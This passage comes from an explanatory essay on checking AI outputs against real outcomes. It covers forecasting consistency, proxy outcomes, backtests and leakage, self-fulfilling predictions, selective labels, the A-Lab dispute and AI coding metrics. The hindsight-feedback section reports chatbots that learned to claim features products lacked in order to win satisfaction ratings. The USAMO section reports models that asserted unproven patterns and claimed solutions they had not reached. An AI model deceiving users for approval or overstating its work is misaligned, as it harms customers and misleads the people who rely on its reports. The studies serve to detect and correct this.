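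*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure a model's inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. The paper applies this measure to ten logical rules. One is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Another concerns conditional forecasts. If a model gives a bill a 0.5 chance of passing, and a 0.4 chance of surviving in court if it passes, it must give a 0.2 chance to both happening. Small discrepancies are normal, because a model may give slightly different answers each time. The paper therefore counts a failure only when the inconsistency is at least as bad as giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1.1.

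They tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions from prediction websites and news articles. The events had all happened after the models' training data ended, so it was also possible to calculate Brier scores. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. For some rules, including the one about conditional forecasts, the correlation was above 0.9, while consistency on other rules hardly predicted accuracy.

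More consistent models tend to be more accurate, probably because more capable models are both, but making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers until they fitted together. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency rules that the program enforced, but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate.

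A consistent forecaster can also be badly wrong. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.1 and its opposite 0.9 passes the first rule, even if the true probabilities are the other way round. Consistency checks can therefore expose some bad forecasts but can't confirm good ones. They are most useful for questions about the distant future, because there are few other ways to judge those forecasts now. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028, so researchers will eventually be able to test whether the correlation also holds over several years. The correlation may be weaker for better forecasters than the models they tested, which all date from 2024 or earlier.

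### From simulation to long-run effect

For drugs and other treatments, people rarely wait for the final outcome before making any judgement. They use a series of *proxy outcomes*, early or measurable results that stand in for the one that matters. *Apodex Discovery* describes work of this kind on the protein shell of a virus that doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. The aim is a shell that manufacturers can produce efficiently, that the immune system doesn't attack and that reaches the right tissue in a living person. In that paper, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) of the AI developer Apodex test AI systems on parts of this problem. A new design might pass through these stages:

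1. A computer model predicts whether the shell will assemble.
2. A laboratory screen measures whether it assembles and packages its genes.
3. Further experiments measure which tissues it reaches in mice and macaques, and how it behaves in human cells.
4. Trials establish whether the treatment is safe and works in patients.
5. Doctors follow patients for years to see whether the benefit lasts.

The early stages are cheaper and faster, but they leave out more of what matters. For example, a shell that packages genes perfectly may still fail to reach the right organ.

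Past drug development gives a rough idea of how well a proxy predicts success. Wang and colleagues classified 10,427 concluded programmes by how far they got, and about 37% ended in approval. If we assume that every approved drug had passed all three phases of clinical trials, approval followed for 40% of the programmes that passed Phase I, 51% of those that passed Phase II and 70% of those that passed Phase III. Passing Phase I therefore hardly changed the odds within this collection. The collection may contain a higher share of successes than drug development as a whole, so these figures aren't the chances for a new candidate. Approval is also a proxy, since regulators decide before anyone knows the long-run effects.

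Another proxy is the quality of the work that led to an output. Wang and colleagues had AI judges read records of how AI systems worked on a problem, without seeing the results, and score qualities such as use of evidence and correction of mistakes. Across 409 attempts, these scores correlated at 0.51 with the measured results. The correlation was 0.65 for tasks in training and running language models. It was weakest, at 0.24, for designing virus shells, the biological work where the final outcome is hardest to obtain.

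### Research ideas before and after execution

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well experts can judge research ideas before anybody tries them. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human researchers and others from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AI ideas scored higher. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas, 19 from humans and 24 from the AI system. They chose topics they knew but were assigned ideas at random. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

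These are the average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Stricter reviewing can't easily explain the difference, because it would have lowered both groups' scores.

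The human ideas scored higher after execution, but with only 43 projects the difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that they were better. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes the difference statistically significant on most measures, but several reviewers scored each project, so their reviews weren't independent evidence about the ideas.

Si and colleagues also examined why the scores fell. The researchers had made about three changes to each idea, mostly to details such as datasets. In six AI ideas, they had replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding these six didn't change the conclusions. The more important reason seems to be that the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work. Some wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded. The later reviewers could see the results, and they also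 noticed problems that weren't apparent in the proposals, such as weak comparisons and high computing requirements.

For most measures, an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. This is good evidence that expert review was a poor substitute for trying the ideas, at least for prompting methods. But the final scores were also opinions, based on short papers. It may take years to find out whether an idea changes how other researchers work, so execution is another proxy, though a better one than reading the proposal.

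The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, and newer models may do better. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments up to June 2026, still finds that AI-generated ideas often get worse when somebody implements them. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict how well an idea will work, which would avoid spending 100 hours on each one. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists this as an open problem. Such a predictor would need many executed ideas to learn from.

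### Advice and the benefit of hindsight

Developers often train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of the chatbots' answers. People usually give these judgements straight after a conversation, before they know how the advice turned out. Liang and colleagues studied how this early feedback affects a chatbot and what changes if people give feedback later.

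They start from the user's *utility*, the total benefit from what happens after the conversation, with later benefits counting for less. They then define two ways of estimating it:

- The *foresight value* is the utility that the user expects, given what the user believes when the conversation ends.
- The *hindsight value* is the utility expected under a separate model of the world, which predicts how the user's decision will turn out.

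A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making false promises, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value as long as the promises don't affect how the world model represents the facts.

In the main test, a simulated customer chose between three products, such as televisions. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the customer could not. The customer required one feature and, in some versions of the task, preferred a lower price. Buying nothing gave a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature gave −1. Buying a product with the feature gave a utility equal to the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid. If two televisions had the required 8K resolution, one for $1,438 and the other for $1,860, buying the cheaper one gave 1 and buying the other gave about 0.77.

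Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on feedback from a large language model that played the customers and chose between two chatbots. In one condition, it chose straight after the conversations. In another, it first learned whether the product the customer had bought met the requirement.

As the chatbots were trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose and utility fell below zero. In the worst result reported for Llama-2-7B, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase gives negative utility, so at least 71% of customers must have bought a product that didn't meet their requirement. The chatbot had learned to claim features the products lacked. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility was +0.18. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice had similar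 results.

Hindsight didn't remove every problem, because the customers learned only about the product they had bought. In one example, dishwashers at $950 and $770 both had the required adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight called the $950 model the only suitable one. The customer bought it and had no way to discover the cheaper option. In another condition, the feedback took all the products into account, and satisfaction and utility matched more closely.

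Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, each in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
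| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the chatbots were almost the same, so they didn't show that one was much worse. Participants didn't spend their own money, they chose from a few fixed questions, and the chatbots' answers had been written in advance. Real customers could ask for proof or look elsewhere. But the false claims worked on people as well as on simulated customers, which is the most important result for anyone who relies on immediate ratings.

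### Whether a simulated outcome counts

The simulated outcomes in this study are checks made when the output is produced, with a model of the world as the verifier. They aren't downstream tests, because nobody uses the output in a simulation. They can be very useful, but they can reveal only consequences that the model predicts.

Predicting the consequences was easy in the shopping task because the table of features already contained the facts. A program could have compared the chatbot's claims with the table and caught the lie about 8K resolution before any purchase. The experiment shows the harm in rewarding a chatbot for what users believe when they can't check its claims, but it provides little evidence about advice whose results nobody can look up, such as whether to change careers.

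Liang and colleagues argue that their method still helps when the world model makes mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. In one test, they replaced the large world model with the small model they were training, which predicted outcomes less accurately. Utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but remained positive.

Feedback based on simulated outcomes has an advantage over immediate ratings, but training can still exploit errors in the world model that the chatbot did not cause. If the world model wrongly predicts that people don't mind noisy refrigerators, a chatbot that recommends noisy refrigerators will get good feedback. Somebody still has to compare the predictions with what happens to real buyers, so simulation reduces the number of downstream tests without replacing them.

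### Testing on outcomes that are already known

Developers can check an AI system's predictions against real outcomes sooner by asking it about the past. In a *backtest*, the system receives only information from before a certain date and predicts something that has since happened. The tester already knows the outcome and can score the prediction immediately.

Wang and colleagues use this approach for drugs that might treat a disease other than the one they were developed for. Their benchmark has 100 public pairs of a drug and a disease, and another 200 that they keep hidden. For each pair, the system predicts how far the drug will get on this scale:

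- 0 if it never passes Phase I
- 0.15 if it passes Phase I
- 0.45 if it passes Phase II
- 0.65 if it passes Phase III
- 1 if regulators approve it for the disease

If development has ended, the error is the distance between the prediction and the final stage. A system that predicts 0.7 for a drug that passed Phase II (0.45) and then failed has an error of 0.25. If the drug has passed Phase II and is still in development, only predictions below 0.45 count as errors, because the drug may yet go further. This is fair to a system that foresees a later success, but it does not penalise too much optimism about unfinished programmes.

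Wang and colleagues rescaled the results so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100. On the public pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.2 without outside help and 61.8 with access to biomedical databases and research tools. GPT-5.5 improved from 53.8 to 56.3. Each figure averages only three runs, which varied by several points, so the smaller improvement in particular may be due to chance.

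Scores like these are evidence of foresight only if the system had no access to the outcomes. Wang and colleagues removed results from the trial records they supplied and filtered other material by date. These precautions control what the system reads during the test, but they can't remove what a model learned in training if the outcome was already public by then.

### When the answer was in the training data

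A model can have information about the answer to a test question without having seen the question itself. A model asked to predict, as of January 2023, whether a country would enter a recession that year may have been trained on a 2024 article about unemployment there. Zhang and Stadie call this *temporal leakage*, and even a little of it has a large effect on Brier scores. Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 without leakage and the event happens, for a score of 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score falls to 0.09, a three-quarters reduction in error.

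A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ended. A much better score on the earlier events suggests leakage. Zhang and Stadie tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's training data ended, so none of the models could have memorised the answers. But four of them did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, so the check would have wrongly flagged them. They probably did better because their knowledge of the world was less out of date for the earlier questions.

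Zhang and Stadie prove that a tester can't distinguish this legitimate advantage from leakage using scores alone. If a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on events before its cutoff, its score without leakage could be 0.15 or any higher value up to 1. Testing more questions doesn't help, so the tester needs other information.

One way to detect leakage is to check for a sudden jump in errors at the training cutoff, since errors should rise gradually if the model's knowledge is only going out of date. Another is to compare the model with one whose training data ended before any of the test events. Suppose the first model's average error rises by 0.05 from events before its cutoff to events after it, and the second model's rises by 0.03 across the same events. If both models' knowledge goes out of date at the same rate, the extra 0.02 is due to leakage.

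These methods worked on models that Zhang and Stadie had deliberately given leaked information. On leading models, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, but no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five other cases where the simple comparison had looked suspicious. The methods could still have missed small amounts, and the second can give the wrong answer if the comparison model is much weaker.

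The choice of questions can leak information too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down, after which journalists write less about it. A tester who makes questions from later news will then ask fewer questions about the company's future than people would have asked at the time. Similarly, if a tester in 2026 can already score a question about whether something will happen by 2040, the answer must be yes. The paper recommends using only questions that the tester could have scored by now whatever the answer was. Date limits on searches can also fail, because a search engine may rank old articles by what became important later.

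Asking about outcomes that don't exist yet avoids all of these problems. Wang and colleagues include one such challenge, in which AI systems rank compounds that might protect nerve cells in Parkinson's disease. The systems must submit their rankings before the organisers reveal any of the test data, and the best candidates will then be tested in a laboratory experiment. No model can have memorised the result, but nobody can score the rankings against it until the experiment is finished.

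## Success without correctness, and correctness without success

Suppose someone with a cold follows a chatbot's advice to take a supplement, feels better within ten days and concludes from this success that the advice was correct. This inference assumes that the advice caused the recovery, that the person would probably not have recovered after bad advice, and that they judged their recovery correctly. Most colds clear up within ten days anyway, so the inference is weak even if the person did get better.

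Success in use is evidence of correctness in the same way as a pass from a verifier. By Bayes' formula, a success multiplies the odds that an output is correct by s/f, where s is the share of correct outputs whose use succeeds and f is the share of incorrect outputs whose use succeeds. If 95% of people recover within ten days after good advice and 90% after useless advice, s/f is about 1.06, so a recovery raises the probability that the advice was good from 50% to only about 51%. If a chatbot suggests a password for an old file and the file opens, s/f is very large, because almost no wrong password would have worked.

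Success can also come from the person using the output. A programmer who asks a model for a function, finds that it crashes and rewrites half of it may end up with a program that works. Someone who sees only the finished program may conclude that the model's code was correct.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A solver can often find the answer to a mathematics problem without being able to justify it. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students that requires full proofs, concerns the expression

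[C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k] / (n + 1)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The contestant must find every positive whole number k for which this is a whole number for all positive whole numbers n. When n = 2, the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. Trying n = 3 and n = 4 reveals no even k that fails. A solver could then guess "all even k", which is right, without having begun the hard part, a proof that even k work for every n. An answer key would give this guess full marks.

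When Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) wrote *Proof or Bluff?*, leading models were scoring about as well as top human contestants in competitions that check only final answers. The researchers had eleven models attempt each of the six USAMO problems four times, and two experienced judges marked each solution, including its reasoning, out of 7. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. No model averaged more than 0.3 points on Problem 5.

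The judges found that models often checked a few small cases and then asserted that the pattern always held. This may be enough when only the answer counts. Some models also called crucial steps trivial. In almost all their solutions, the models claimed to have solved the problem.

These scores don't measure how often a right answer came from bad reasoning, because USAMO problems are also harder than those in the answer-only contests. The models are old, too, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved most of the research problems in First Proof's third batch.

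In one solution, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition in Problem 5 but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame this on training that rewards a single, clearly marked answer.

A right answer is weaker evidence of valid reasoning when the answer is easier to guess. Suppose 40 of 100 solutions are valid and a quarter of the 60 invalid ones still reach the right answer. Then 55 solutions have the right answer, and 73% of those are valid. If only one of the 60 invalid solutions had reached it, the figure would be 98%.

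Training that rewards only final answers gives a flawed argument that happens to reach the right answer the same reward as a sound one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train for valid reasoning directly. They trained a verifier to score proofs as human experts would: 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fatally flawed one.

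The verifier could also be right for the wrong reasons, earning the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing errors that the proof didn't contain. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors were real. With this addition, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier's scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before.

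They then trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work. The reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. A worthless proof received 0 if the model rated it perfect, but 0.24 if the model accurately listed its errors. This gave the model an incentive to report its errors, which training only on final answers does not provide.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. The results show that a model trained on graded reasoning can write valid proofs, but not how much the grading in training contributed, because the model also used a great deal of computing time. It started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times and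 revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to predict which patients are unlikely to survive. The model marks 20 patients, the doctors withhold treatment from them, and 18 die. If the doctors had treated all 20, only 8 would have died.

The hospital's records show that the model was right about 18 of the 20 patients, or 90%. With treatment, it would have been right about only 8, or 40%. Using the model led to ten deaths that treatment would have prevented, and those deaths count as correct predictions. The records can't show that the deaths were preventable, because they don't include what would have happened with treatment.

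The prediction was also ambiguous. If it meant that the patients would die without treatment, it was right 18 times. But a doctor deciding whether to withhold treatment needs to know who would die even with it, and in that sense the prediction was right only 8 times.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a more realistic case, though still a hypothetical one. A medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best predictions, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it would have helped most.

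These invented numbers show the effect on the model's measured accuracy:

| | Fast-growing tumours | Slow-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 50 of 100 survive | 70 of 100 survive | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 20 of 100 survive | 70 of 100 survive | 0.75 |

AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The new policy causes 30 deaths and raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.75, because it widens the gap between the two groups.

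van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple setting, in which doctors used to treat either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors now reserve it for the group with the better predictions, the AUC can't fall. The change does harm if doctors used to treat everyone, but it helps if they used to treat no one. A rising AUC is therefore compatible with either, and someone has to look up the old policy to find out which it was.

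A medical model's AUC, a measure of how accurately it ranks patients by risk, can fall because doctors are using the model successfully. Suppose a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors start giving them a preventive drug that nobody received before. If the drug works well, many of the predicted heart attacks never happen, so the model looks less accurate. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

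A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. If the same predictions are calibrated both before and after doctors start using them, the outcome must be as common as before among people given the same risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore conclude that the model was useless for making decisions. This goes a little too far, since a model that let doctors stop an ineffective treatment would leave survival unchanged but spare patients the side effects.

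Their simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling predictions without extreme assumptions, but they don't show how common such predictions are in real hospitals. A hospital could find out whether its own model helps, without measuring the model's accuracy, by randomly choosing which patients' doctors see the predictions and comparing survival between the two groups.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

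People usually see outcomes only for the outputs they acted on. If a laboratory tests the ten compounds a model ranks highest, it learns how many of them work but not how many good compounds the model ranked lower. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives two examples. A court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases him, and an employer can observe the job performance only of people it hires.

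Suppose a bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 loan applications, and 570 of those borrowers repay. The approvals were right 95% of the time, but the bank doesn't know how many of the 400 people it refused would have repaid. It could be anywhere from none to all of them, so the share of all applicants who would repay could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

The bank can narrow this range by approving some of the refused applicants at random. If it lends to 40 of the 400 and 32 repay, it loses money on eight loans but can estimate that about 80% of the 400 would have repaid, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. On that estimate, the model wrongly predicted default for about 320 people and was right about only 65% of the 1,000 applicants. The bank may still be right to refuse such applicants if a default costs it more than four times what it earns from a repaid loan.

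Retraining the model on past approvals doesn't solve the problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the model accepts only one kind of case and every outcome it then receives is the same. No amount of this data can show that the model is wrong about the cases it rejects. Decisions can also change how people behave. For instance, applicants may alter their finances to suit the model, so the estimate from the 40 random loans may not stay accurate for long.

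Without random acceptance, analysts need assumptions about who was accepted. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that, among cases with the same recorded information, acceptance was unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of acceptance. The first assumption fails if a judge considers something the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Random acceptance makes both assumptions true for the cases it covers.

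Randomising isn't always possible, though. Nobody would withdraw life support at random to test a prediction. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes randomising the method of screening job applicants as the ideal comparison, but had to rely on a firm's past records, which contained no interview outcomes for applicants the firm hadn't interviewed.

Differences between decision-makers can partly replace a lottery. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, and one judge releases 90% of defendants while another releases 60%, the lenient judge releases some people whom the strict judge would have detained. Analysts can then see how those people behave after release, but they learn nothing about defendants whom every judge detains.

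Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) applies this to neurological patients, whose treatment decisions determine which recoveries can be observed. It evaluates predictions against the real outcome when that is clear, and otherwise against experts' guesses about what would have happened. This is better than leaving out patients whose outcomes are unclear, but if the experts share the treating doctors' pessimism, a model that reproduces it will still score well.

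### The A-Lab's new materials

Even when an output causes the result and people observe it, they may misjudge whether it was a success. Chemists had a long dispute over this after November 2023, when Szymanski and other researchers published a paper originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making solid compounds that computer models predict should be stable. The robots mix and heat powders, then record how the product scatters X-rays. This gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged, which a program analyses to determine whether the product contains the intended compound. The paper reported that the A-Lab made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

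Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They looked most closely at 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, two of which had needed human help. They found at least one of these problems in 35 of them:

- In 24 cases, the target differed from a known compound only in having its atoms in a regular order, and there was no evidence of that order.
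- In 18 cases, the calculated pattern was a very poor match for the measured one.
- In 8 cases, the team had compared the measurements with a different structure from the one predicted.
- In 3 cases, the compound was already in the standard database.

The most instructive problem is the missing atomic order. Magnesium and nickel atoms, for example, can occupy the same positions in a crystal either at random or in a regular arrangement. The A-Lab's target, Mg3NiO4, had a regular arrangement, which should produce extra peaks in the diffraction pattern. The measured pattern lacked these peaks and closely matched that of a random mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists had studied for years.

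The new and known versions of a compound of lead, tin and antimony were expected to produce almost identical X-ray patterns. The test would therefore have given nearly the same result whichever version the robots had made, so s/f was close to 1 and a good match was almost no evidence for the new version.

Leeman and colleagues argue that looking for a match with the target is the wrong test when so many materials are already known. They say a chemist should also check whether known compounds, leftover ingredients or mixtures of them would explain the X-ray pattern equally well. They accept that the robots' work was impressive, and mainly blame the automated X-ray analysis and the use of predictions that ignore random arrangements of atoms.

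Gerbrand Ceder, whose group built the A-Lab, had replied to an earlier version of this criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he provided more data to support the claim that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In an *Author Correction* published in Nature in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They also removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 of these, or 63% of the 57 targets, and classed 4 as inconclusive. Reviewers checked the re-analysis. The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis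 of inorganic materials*.

Leeman and colleagues examined a different set of 36 products from the 36 in the correction. They counted only full successes, including the two that needed human help, while the A-Lab team's total also included products in which the target made up less than half of the material. The team concedes the point about novelty in the correction, but the two sides still disagree about how many compounds the program identified correctly. The corrected rate of 63% may fairly measure how often the A-Lab makes a compound on its list, but it doesn't measure how often the lab discovers one, which was the more exciting claim in 2023.

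### When a correct output doesn't help

People can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that an output was wrong because its use failed, when the cause may have been bad luck. Suppose an AI system correctly recommends a treatment that works for 80% of patients over another that works for 60%. If one patient receives each treatment and their results are independent, there is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that only the patient on the worse treatment recovers. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues for this reason that outcomes measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker has enough information to learn the true probabilities.

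A correct output can also fail because the user doesn't understand or adopt it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

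When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The gap was smaller for choosing what to do. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

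The conversations reveal where the correct diagnoses were lost:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, performance was about 26 percentage points lower in conversations with users than when the models were given the full scenario. Users often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes, such as giving opposite advice to two users who described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words.

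At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were relevant. In the users' final lists, 38.7% of the conditions were relevant, which is hardly better, so the users weren't good at picking out the right suggestions.

This is only partly a case of correct outputs that failed in use, because in about three in ten conversations the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and in many of the others it mentioned one alongside wrong ones. But the models' medical knowledge was still much better than the participants' answers suggested, so judging the models by that knowledge alone would have overestimated their usefulness.

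Common pre-release tests would not have revealed the problem. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

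The study appeared in February 2026, but its participants used the models between August and October 2024, so the models are now about two years old. According to CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, OpenAI cited internal data in replying that its current models are significantly better at answering health questions. The article also quotes Ethan Goh of Stanford University, who points out that people may describe their own symptoms differently from made-up ones. They may also try harder when they are really ill, or be too frightened to think clearly.

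Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written by a co-author of the study, says that tests of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. Some of that evidence comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which tests the recommendations of a product OpenAI launched in January 2026, but without members of the public. Better recommendations would help the users who describe their symptoms well. Another trial with human participants would be needed to find out whether newer chatbots also get the missing symptoms out of people, and whether people then follow the right suggestion. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) reports that the Oxford team plans to repeat its trial in other countries and languages, and over time.

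## When the outcome comes too late or the measure is gamed

Even when success in use is good evidence of correctness, somebody has to decide how long to wait for it. A company can judge AI-written code on the day a reviewer accepts it, after two weeks without problems, or after two years of use. Later judgements cover more of what matters, but by then the company may have built other software on the code and replaced the model that wrote it.

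### How far downstream to look

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the researchers attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46 times, to the developers' use of AI.

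The quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that were merged dropped from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly.

But a merge shows only that the company accepted the code, and humans were reviewing less of it. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, as AI reviewers took over much of the work. If reviewers become more lenient, the merge rate can stay steady while quality falls. In an invented example, 90% of pull requests are sound, and reviewers merge 98% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. They merge about 91% of all pull requests, and 3% of those merged are unsound. If only 80% are sound and hurried reviewers merge 60% of the unsound ones, they still merge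 about 90% of the total, but 13% of those merged are unsound.

Reviewers elsewhere may also be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers at least 54,000 merged pull requests per quarter, reports that human reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not AI wrote the code. This is only weak evidence, since cleaner or wordier code would also lower that rate.

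A revert is better evidence than a merge, because it usually means somebody found a problem after the company accepted the code. But reverts come after a delay, so rapid growth makes them look rarer. Suppose developers eventually revert 2% of all changes, always a year after merging, and the number of changes triples in that year, roughly as it did at this company. This month's reverts come from last year's changes, which were a third as numerous, so the revert share drops to about 0.7% with no improvement in quality. If the newest changes were twice as bad, the revert share wouldn't reflect that for another year. Most reverts probably come sooner than this, so the actual distortion is smaller.

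He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the 7 and 14 days after AI-written code merged. The developers responsible for that code were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. If defects surfaced at a steady rate and half took longer than six months, a 14-day window would catch only about 5% of them. Over the whole period, bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code, and they conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly.

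Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at whether the software reached users. Using data on more than 100,000 developers, they matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the agents arrived to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on Apple's, Google's or Chrome's stores.

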